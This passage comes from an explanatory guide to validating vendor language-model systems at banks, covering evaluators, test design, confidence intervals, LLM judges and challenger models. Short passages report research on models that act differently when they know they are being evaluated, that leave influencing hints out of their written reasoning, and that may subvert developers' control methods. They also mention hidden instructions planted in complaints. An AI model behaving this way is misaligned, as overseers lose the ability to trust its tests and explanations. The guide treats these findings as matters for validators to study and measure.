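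Security attestations cover a vendor's controls rather than its model's design. In a SOC 2 report, a common type, an independent accountant gives an opinion on controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The bank needs this kind of assurance before it sends customers' complaints to a vendor, because the complaints are full of personal information.

### Do outside evaluators help?

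In autumn 2026, two large vendors began letting outsiders see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has six people, who use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

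These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR negotiated the right to say so, but a bank's validator who reads the assessment still has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

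OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert developers' methods for aligning and controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

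All this is good for the public, but it does little to show that a model suits a bank's use. The evaluators assess whether advanced models, or the companies that build them, could cause severe harm. A model could pass every one of these reviews and still miss the headscarf complaint, and one that did badly on a test of dangerous capabilities could be excellent at sorting complaints. The evaluators also don't have the bank's prompt or policy documents, and they may examine versions that the bank never uses.

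A bank also cannot treat these reviews like a financial audit, where accepted rules determine what the auditor must see and report. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund these evaluators.

Validators should still read the reports, mostly for the problems they reveal. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests often overlook deception, for example, a bank would have reason to give less weight to the system card's section on deception. Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown in earlier joint work that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behavior, so a bank that tests a model on neat, obviously artificial complaints may get better results than it would with real ones. Real complaints, with their typing errors and digressions, are a safer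 basis for a test.

### Can the model explain its own decisions?

A business unit may object that the validators are making this too difficult, since anyone can ask the model why it left a complaint unflagged. The model will immediately produce an explanation in clear English, which a credit scorecard cannot do. Many models also generate reasoning text before they answer, and the bank could keep it as a record of each decision.

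Breeden replies that a request for an explanation is a new query, with the earlier answer added to the input. The model then generates plausible text about that answer, and the text is no easier to explain than the answer was. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

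Reasoning that a model writes before its answer could be more reliable, because it can influence the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted option, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it omitted the hint than when it mentioned it.

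Written reasoning can still be informative. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) found that when a hint was so complex that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always revealed it. But the bank's task of flagging complaints seems easier. A model can usually decide without writing anything down, so something can influence the decision without appearing in the text. All these experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may be more faithful, but the bank would need evidence of that for its own system before relying on the explanations.

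Switching reasoning on only for validation doesn't solve the problem because, as Breeden points out, it changes the model's output. Validators would then be testing a different system from the one customers use.

Validators can learn more by changing the input and observing the decision. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention established methods, such as SHAP and LIME, that estimate how much each word contributed to an output by varying the input many times. These methods take a lot of computation for long texts and explain only one decision at a time. Adapting the hint experiment takes less. Suppose call-center staff give every complaint a category before the system reads it. The validators take 200 serious complaints that the system flags correctly without a category, label them all "fees" and run them again. If 30 lose their flags, compared with 4 in a second run without the label, the label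 is influencing the decision. If only 6 of the 30 explanations mention the label, the bank shouldn't use the explanations as evidence of why the system made a decision. It should also stop sending the label to the model, which it can do without the vendor's help.

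## How is a language-model system tested before it is approved?

Validators who cannot inspect a model's design have to rely mostly on testing what the system does. They decide which error matters most and how much of it the bank can accept. Then they collect real cases, have experts decide the right answer to each, run the system on them and count the errors. None of this is technically difficult, but a careless choice at any step can make a bad system look acceptable.

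### Setting the tolerance first

For the complaints system, the most important error is a missed escalation, so the main measure is the miss rate, the share of complaints needing escalation that the system doesn't flag. The bank also needs to limit needless flags, because a system that flagged every complaint would have a miss rate of zero. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 monthly complaints need escalation. If the system needlessly flags 10% of the other 9,800, specialists get 980 extra complaints a month.

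Suppose the bank will accept a miss rate of up to 5%. This threshold is a business judgment that no statistical method can supply, although the miss rate of the staff who used to sort the complaints is a sensible starting point. The bank should write the threshold down before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a business unit that gets 6% may then decide that 7% is acceptable. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) adds that a threshold needs a stated consequence, such as sending failures to human review.

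### Choosing and labeling the cases

The test cases should come from the bank's own records. Payzun and colleagues point out that public benchmarks may not reflect the bank's products or mix of languages. The model may also have seen the benchmark questions during training, a problem known as *contamination*. Private complaints largely avoid both problems, so validators shouldn't add complaints from public databases to the test set.

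If only 2% of complaints need escalation, validators would have to read about 20,000 random complaints to find 400 serious ones. Using complaints that staff escalated in the past is quicker, but it leaves out the ones staff overlooked, which are probably the subtlest. A better set would also include serious complaints found by rereading a random sample of the unescalated ones, and cases that came back to the bank through an ombudsman or a court. If the records have no useful categories, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest grouping texts by *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and sampling from every group. Validators who take extra cases from a rare group have to reweight the results to match the real mix before they report an overall rate.

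The developers should not see the test cases. If they keep adjusting the prompt until the system handles those 400 complaints well, the result is weak evidence of how it will handle the next 400.

Two experts should then label each complaint without seeing the system's answer or each other's label. *Tiny Moves* (2026) describes a similar blind protocol that counted an error only when both raters flagged it. A bank worried about missed escalations should instead send a complaint to a third expert whenever only one of the two would escalate it.

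Simple agreement between the experts can be misleading. Suppose each marks 50 of 1,000 complaints as serious, but they agree on only 35 of them. They still give the same label to 970 complaints, or 97%, because most complaints are obviously harmless. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

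Here chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is about 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the experts disagree this much, the bank's policy may be too vague for any system to follow, and the bank should clarify it before attributing errors to the model.

### What do 12 misses in 400 show?

Validators should test the system as customers will use it, with the same prompt, documents, filters, model version and settings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that the development and production environments can produce different outputs from the same prompt and settings, so some cases are worth running in both.

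Suppose the 400 complaints are a fair sample of those that need escalation, and the system misses 12. The miss rate in the test is 3%, but another 400 complaints would have given a somewhat different figure. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. If validators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the Wilson interval is

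$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With an observed error rate of *p* = 0.03 on *n* = 400 test cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. Because the interval extends above the 5% tolerance, the test has not shown that the system meets it, even though the observed rate is only 3%.

The margin is very thin, since 11 misses would have put the upper end at 4.9%. A one-sided 95% limit, which bounds only how high the rate could plausibly be, would give 4.7% even with 12 misses. Either calculation is defensible, but a business unit with a launch date will prefer the one-sided limit, so the test plan should specify the method as well as the tolerance. It should also specify what happens after a narrow failure. If validators test 800 cases and find 24 misses, the interval narrows to between 2.0%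 and 4.4%. But a team that adds cases only when it dislikes the result, and stops as soon as the system passes, will approve too many bad systems.

Many reports use a simpler formula, *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that this formula makes small tests look too precise. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a system makes no errors, the interval shrinks to zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate must be zero. A system with a true miss rate of 1% would get through 300 cases without a miss about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a rate of about 1% is still plausible after a perfect score. At this bank, that rate would mean two missed escalations a month.

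The overall miss rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 40 of the 400 complaints allege discrimination, and 5 of the 12 misses are among them. The miss rate for discrimination is then 12.5%, with an interval from about 5.5% to 26%, so even the low end of that interval exceeds the tolerance. For this reason, Payzun and colleagues want reports to include results by category and the worst failures. But validators who search through 30 categories will find some that look bad by chance, so they should confirm a suspicious result on fresh cases.

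### Why do identical calls give different answers?

Sampling is one reason, and many vendors let customers control its randomness with a setting called *temperature*. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model gives "escalate" 80% and "do not escalate" 20% at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely word.

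Identical calls at temperature zero should therefore give identical answers, but often they don't. Computers round long decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which traced most of the variation to the load on the vendor's servers. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with load, can change the order of the arithmetic. If two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too. Thinking Machines Lab released software that removes the effect, but only whoever runs the model can install it. Some models don't offer a temperature setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users cannot set GPT-5's temperature.

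Some models' outputs vary much more than others' when the same call is repeated. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical calls at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with a small Llama model. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested financial tasks and found that models with 7 to 8 billion weights were fully consistent, while one with 120 billion was consistent 12.5% of the time. The paper classed the larger model as non-compliant for regulated work.

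That verdict seems too strict for many uses, because two differently worded answers can contain the same decision. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked a model 50 times for the best music album ever, in exactly 20 words. At one setting they got 23 different texts, all naming the same album. For the complaints system, validators should count how often the flag changes and ignore changes in wording.

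### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running the system is cheap compared with having experts label complaints, so a team may run each of its 400 cases five times and report 2,000 results. These are worth far less than 2,000 separate complaints, because a complaint that the system misses once will probably be missed again. For *n* cases with *m* runs each, the equivalent number of independent cases is

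$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ measures how alike the answers to the same complaint are. It is 1 if they never differ, and 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different complaints. With ρ = 0.8, the 2,000 answers are worth 2,000/4.2, or about 476 cases. If 3% of the answers are misses, a team that ignores this will report an interval of 2.3% to 3.8%, when the honest one is about 1.8% to 4.9%. That is just inside the tolerance, and with ρ = 0.9 it would be just outside.

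The mistake can be much larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) ran many trials per prompt and found that confidence intervals that accounted for trials sharing a prompt were a median of 4.1 times as wide as ordinary Wilson intervals. Complaints can also lack independence, for instance if 30 customers send the same template letter.

Informa Connect gives an example of good reporting in which a system scores 0.88 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across twenty runs. The standard deviation is useful, but it measures only the variation between runs on one fixed set of cases. If that set is unrepresentative, all twenty scores could be close together and still be a poor guide to how well the system will handle next month's complaints.

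Repeats are better for finding unstable cases, which a stable average can hide. In the GPT-5 experiment, the model wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. Its success rate was close to 96% in each of three runs, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. If the complaints system flags a fraud report in only three runs out of five, whether the customer gets help depends on chance. The bank could run every complaint three times and escalate it if any run flags it, though this would produce more needless flags.

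### How much does the wording matter?

A system can give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt and still change its answer when someone rephrases that prompt. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical data and asked them to rank genes. For some models, small changes in the request produced lists with very little in common. Each version of the request gave highly stable results, so repeated runs of a single version would not have revealed the problem.

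*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) measured the effect on a task closer to complaint sorting. A language model labeled job tasks as exposed to automation or not, then relabeled 1,000 of them using three paraphrases of the prompt that kept every rule and threshold. The new labels matched the old ones 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. So a harmless-looking edit might change more than one label in ten, although the sample drew equally from every exposure level and probably had more borderline cases than usual.

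The bank can deal with this sensitivity in its own prompt by freezing the prompt and repeating the test after any edit, but it can't control how customers write. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest swapping in synonyms and adding misspellings, then checking whether the output still means the same. Validators could make these changes to complaints that the system flags correctly, count how many it no longer flags, and compare that with the number it misses when they rerun the originals.

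Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, combine repetition and rewording in one framework. Validators run a fixed task many times, each in a new session, and sort the answers into outcomes such as "flag" and "no flag". The share of runs with each outcome forms a baseline distribution. They then change something and compare the new distribution *q* with the baseline *p*, for example by the total variation distance:

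$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If the system flags a complaint in 95% of runs, and in 80% after the validators add a few spelling mistakes, the distance between the two distributions of answers is 0.15. The changes can be close paraphrases, things a user might plausibly add, demographic details or deliberate attempts to stress the system. The method uses only the model's answers, so it works on a rented model. A bank can also test controls this way, for example by comparing the distributions with and without a new filter.

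In one test, the prompt described a borrower with an income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. Its rules classed anyone with a debt-to-income ratio between 30% and 50% as a medium risk, so this borrower, at 40%, was a medium risk. The test asked the question in five ways, 100 times each at three temperatures, and the share of wrong "high risk" answers depended strongly on the phrasing. Telling the model to review the ratio was not enough to fix the problem, and rewording sometimes made it worse. One version produced answers that began with "high risk" and then corrected themselves. Such answers count as errors if the bank's software reads only the first line, but not if a person reads to the end.

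The experiment is a good demonstration but a poor guide to error rates. It used one small model and a single borrower, so its many runs contain no information about other borrowers. The temperatures ranged from 0.8 to 2.0, higher than a bank would normally choose for classification. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also acknowledge that nobody can verify through a vendor's API that the runs are independent. A bank that adopts the framework should test it on a few hundred different complaints and run each one a handful of times.

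### Rare and severe failures

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but serious failures. Validators would have to test about 30,000 complaints to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a failure that affects one complaint in 10,000. Repeating a test can also miss rare answers. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino increased the number of runs in one of their album tests from 50 to 300, the number of different answers rose from 7 to 11, and all four new answers were rare.

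They propose weighting each outcome by its severity, which gives an expected loss:

$$L = \sum_i p_i C_i$$

where *C* is the cost of outcome *i*. This is better than treating all errors alike, but the result may depend on very little data. Suppose one of the 12 missed complaints reports a fraud still in progress, which the bank scores at 1,000 points, and the other 11 score 10 points each. The total is 1,110, and it would have been about 90% lower if that one complaint had not been in the sample. The bank should show the severe cases individually next to any weighted total.

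Validators must therefore write *stress cases*. The design review should already have suggested many, such as an allegation on the last page of a long letter or an instruction to the model hidden in a complaint. Payzun and colleagues add ambiguous requests, conflicting evidence and failures the bank has seen before. Stress results don't belong in the miss rate because the validators chose the cases to be hard. If the system fails 6 of 50, that doesn't show how often customers will trigger those failures. Validators would do better to list the cases that the system must pass every time and require a separate safeguard wherever it can't. For example, a keyword rule could send every complaint containing "fraud" to a person, regardless of the model's answer.

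No set of stress cases is complete, so the bank also has to keep checking after launch.

### Can another language model grade the answers?

Validators can compare a yes-or-no flag directly with the experts' label, but written answers are harder to grade. Suppose the bank also wants the system to summarize each complaint for the specialist, and validators want to know how many of 5,000 summaries are accurate. Experts might have time to read only 200. Many teams would give the rest to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's outputs.

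The judge's raw score is misleading because the judge makes mistakes of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct it with a formula from medical testing. Validators first have experts label some summaries that the judge has also graded. From these they estimate the share of accurate summaries that the judge accepts, *q*₁, and the share of inaccurate ones that it rejects, *q*₀. If the judge accepts a share *p* of all the summaries, the corrected estimate is

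$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 95 of 100 accurate summaries and rejects 60 of 100 inaccurate ones. If it accepts 84% of the 5,000, the corrected share of accurate summaries is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1), or 80%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, runs from about 73% to 89%. That is surprisingly wide for 5,000 graded summaries. If the experts had instead labeled a random 200 summaries and found 160 accurate, the Wilson interval would have been narrower, at 74% to 85%.

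So a judge doesn't necessarily save expert labor. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and human labels alone gave a more precise estimate in every case. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, using a judge did make the estimate more precise. A bank can run this calculation after a small pilot and drop the judge if it doesn't improve precision.

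The denominator in the formula, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a low J makes the correction unstable, and that reusing error rates measured on another model's answers is risky. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, sharing error rates between models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. *BenGER* (2026) found that its main judge of German legal answers, when measured against an expert, was a good enough substitute for a human reviewer on answers written by people, but not on answers written by language models. Validators should therefore calibrate a judge on outputs from the system under test, and recalibrate it if the bank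 changes the model.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) prefers *prediction-powered inference*. Its simplest form takes the judge's average score on all the test outputs and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores (human minus judge) on the labeled examples. Fiedler found a refined version more stable when the judge is weak, but Lee and colleagues point out that the method can be biased if the share of good answers differs between the labeled examples and the test set. The choice mostly depends on how the bank picked its labeled examples. Arawjo's method suits a random sample of the test outputs, while the formula above suits a set in which validators deliberately included plenty of bad summaries. Arawjo's software requires a bare minimum of 15 human labels.

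An LLM judge that agrees well with people can still give misleading results, so reporting the agreement is not enough. Arawjo gives an example in which a judge with "substantial agreement" would have led researchers to publish a false finding. A small, consistent bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so with enough data it can look like a real difference between two systems.

Recent studies disagree about which way judges err.

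| Study | What the judge graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Consensus* (2025) | Feedback on students' faulty programs | Accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught under 25% of invalid feedback |
| *UDHRBench* (2026) | Whether answers respected human rights | Three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) | Answers from a policy assistant | Scored correctness at 1.44 out of 2, against 1.24 from people, with a kappa of 0.14 |
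| *Beyond Case Law* (2026) | Answers to legal questions | Agreed with people on 88.3%; nearly all the errors were correct answers marked wrong |
| *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) | Whether reports matched known security flaws | Agreed with experts on 48 of 50 |

The judges in the last two studies could compare each answer with an official answer or a known flaw, which probably explains much of their success. The judge in *Unjamming Deferrals* also did better, with a kappa of 0.40, when it checked whether answers followed from the retrieved text it was given. For the bank, this suggests asking a judge narrow questions it can check against the complaint, such as "Does the summary state the amount the customer lost?", rather than "Is this a good summary?"

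Judges are also inconsistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a judge compare the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. The verdicts flipped 6.4% of the time on average, and 20% of the pairs got at least one dissenting verdict, although the overall winner never changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average flip rate of 13.6%. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that changes in formatting hurt reliability more than changes in meaning did, and that expensive judges were not always better than cheap ones.

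Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because they make some of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

The judge's prompt needs its own held-out test. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned a judge's prompt on 540 human-labeled examples using a DeepSeek model, then tested it on 108 new ones. DeepSeek's agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, fell from 0.56 to 0.35, while that of another model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71. If the team had checked only the tuning examples, it would have badly overestimated DeepSeek. Informa Connect recommends keeping a separate validation file for the judge, with its criteria, its calibration against experts and a record of changes. If the judge is a rented model, its vendor can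 change it too, so a shift in the scores may come from the judge rather than the system under test.

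## What does comparison with a challenger model show?

A miss rate of 3% is hard to interpret on its own. If the test complaints were easy, a keyword search might have done as well, and if they were hard, other systems might miss far more. Validators can check by running another system on the same complaints. Banks call the system in use the *champion* and the alternative the *challenger*.

Banks used challenger models long before they used language models from vendors. Slides from U.S. Bank quote 2015 guidance in which the Federal Reserve told firms to use benchmark or challenger models to assess their main models for all material portfolios. The method suits a vendor's language model because validators need only the model's answers.

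### Four kinds of challenger

Another vendor's model is the easiest challenger to set up, because the bank can send it the same prompt and documents. If the challenger catches complaints that the champion misses, the weakness probably lies in the champion's model, and the bank knows that something better is available. The comparison is fair only if somebody has adapted the prompt to the challenger, because a prompt that developers spent six months tuning for one model may work badly with another.

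An open-weight model will often be less accurate than the best rented ones, but the bank can keep it unchanged for years, though only if it runs the model on its own computers. Many companies rent out access to open-weight models, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that services offering the same model differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they handled errors. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services hourly for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive, whether or not the model was open-weight.

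Comparing the large language model (LLM) with a simple classifier or a set of keyword rules shows whether the bank needs an LLM at all. In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026), a small model with 300 million weights, trained on labeled examples, classified 61.9% of the inconsistencies correctly, against 61.3% for GPT-5.4 with a prompt. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that small trained models beat much larger commercial ones at classifying political texts. LLMs can do better when labeled examples are scarce. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) found that lightweight LLMs could beat FinBERT, an older model specialized in finance, with little or no training on the task. A bank with years of sorted complaints has plenty of labeled examples, so a trained classifier is well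 worth testing.

Human experts are slow and expensive, but they are the challenger least like a language model. The natural choice is the staff who used to sort the complaints. Validators should score the staff's decisions against labels from a separate group of experts, since anyone who helped set the labels would have an unfair advantage.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Suppose the validators run the bank's old classifier on the 400 serious complaints from the earlier test. The rented system missed 12 of them, and the classifier misses 22. The 95% intervals for the two miss rates overlap (1.7% to 5.2% and 3.7% to 8.2%), but this doesn't show that the difference is luck, because comparing the intervals ignores that both systems read the same complaints.

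| | Classifier flags | Classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Rented system flags** | 375 | 13 |
| **Rented system misses** | 3 | 9 |

For 384 of the complaints, the two systems were either both right or both wrong, which gives no reason to prefer one of them. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 16. If the systems were equally good, each of these 16 would be as likely to favor one system as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3, in either direction, is

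$$2\times\frac{\binom{16}{0}+\binom{16}{1}+\binom{16}{2}+\binom{16}{3}}{2^{16}} \approx 0.02$$

So luck is an unlikely explanation, and the rented system does seem to miss fewer complaints. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used this exact version of the test to compare a Yiddish language model with a general one. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) switches to an approximation when there are 25 or more such cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that pairing adds precision without requiring new test cases.

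Validators should also report the size of the difference, which here is 2.5 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 4.4. At 200 serious complaints a month, the rented system would catch about five more than the classifier, though the true figure could be anywhere from one to nine. The bank then has to decide whether the extra complaints caught justify using a model it can't inspect.

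The result would mean little if the rented system flagged more complaints overall. The classifier produces a score, so the validators can move its threshold until both systems flag the same number of complaints, and then compare the complaints each system misses.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two systems are equally good, especially when they differ on only a few cases. If the bank wants to return to the classifier because it is simpler, it should decide in advance how many extra misses it would accept and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference in misses is below that limit.

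### Using disagreements to find missed complaints

McNemar's test requires experts to label the cases first. A challenger can also help experts choose which unlabeled live complaints to read. The bank runs both systems on the month's 10,000 complaints and has a specialist read every complaint that only the challenger flagged, since specialists already see the ones the champion flags. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes a similar use of two models to build a queue of disputed cases for specialists.

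This can be expensive. Suppose each system misses 10% of the 200 serious complaints and flags 10% of the 9,800 harmless ones. If the two systems' false flags are independent, the challenger will flag about 880 harmless complaints that the champion did not, and specialists will have to read them all to find at most 20 serious ones that the champion missed. A bank might run the comparison for one month each quarter instead of continuously.

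If the bank starts escalating every complaint that either system flags, the challenger becomes part of the bank's complaint-handling system. Similarly, under the 2015 guidance in U.S. Bank's slides, benchmark models that contribute to a firm's final estimates should themselves be subject to model risk management.

Two summaries of a complaint will nearly always be worded differently, so validators need a way to detect disagreement in written answers other than comparing the wording. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first model's answer and measures how probable the wording is under the second model. Answers with very low probability are more likely to be wrong. The probabilities come from the second model, so a bank could use its own open-weight challenger to check a rented champion.

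A second model can also look for errors directly. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one Claude model had written. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer. A cheap outside model was no better than the original. The evidence is somewhat weak, because Song could not verify many of the records for the same-model reviews and had to exclude one set.

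### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Comparing the two systems' outputs can reveal a missed complaint only if one of them catches it. If both miss it, the complaint stays in the ordinary queue and nobody reads it. This is the main objection to using one language model to check another, and it is stronger the more their errors overlap.

Call the two miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if a miss by one system makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they miss exactly the same complaints. By definition, *r* is the covariance of the two errors, which is P(both wrong) − *p*₁*p*₂, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use:

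$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each system misses 10% of the complaints that need escalation and *r* = 0, they miss the same 1%, so reviewing the disagreements finds 90% of the champion's misses. If *r* = 0.5, they miss the same 5.5%, and the review finds only 45%. At this bank, where the champion would miss 20 serious complaints a month, the review would find 18 of them if *r* = 0 and 9 if *r* = 0.5.

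*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

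In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They used a measure that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

The 60% in Kim and colleagues' study is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it would be a mistake to use it as *r* in the formula. A complaints system has only one possible wrong answer for each complaint, so two systems that are both wrong always agree. The bank needs to know how often the two systems are both wrong about the same complaint.

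Several 2026 studies measured that correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Hossain and colleagues, whose ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three were right on more than 90% of one set of comparisons, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56.

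A model's errors seem to resemble another model's more than they resemble people's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of the two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The gap was wider in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), in which people and four models tried to spot fake legal evidence in images.

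| Pair | Error correlation | Champion's misses found, if both miss 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, fake evidence (*Can You Trust What You See?*) | 0.66 to 0.84 | 14% to 31% |
| Claude Sonnet and Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | 0.60 | 36% |
| Three leading models as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 40% |
| People and one model (Shi and colleagues) | 0.41 | 53% |
| Nine models, sentence logic (Kohli) | 0.39 | 55% |
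| People and one model, fake evidence (*Can You Trust What You See?*) | 0.26 to 0.34 | 59% to 67% |

The last column applies the formula to the complaints example. It is only a rough guide, since none of the studies involved bank complaints and the tasks and error rates were very different. Still, the evidence suggests that a second leading model would probably leave a large share of the champion's misses undiscovered.

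A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%.

### Choosing a challenger that fails differently

Choosing a challenger from a different company doesn't ensure that its errors will differ from those of the model being validated. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct relationship between the models. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as Google's models did with each other.

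Gorbett and colleagues tested the idea on 15 open-weight models by training simple classifiers to judge from each model's internal state whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Some overlap would occur even if the errors were uncorrelated, so a small fall in correlation has a limited effect, which a less accurate challenger can cancel out.

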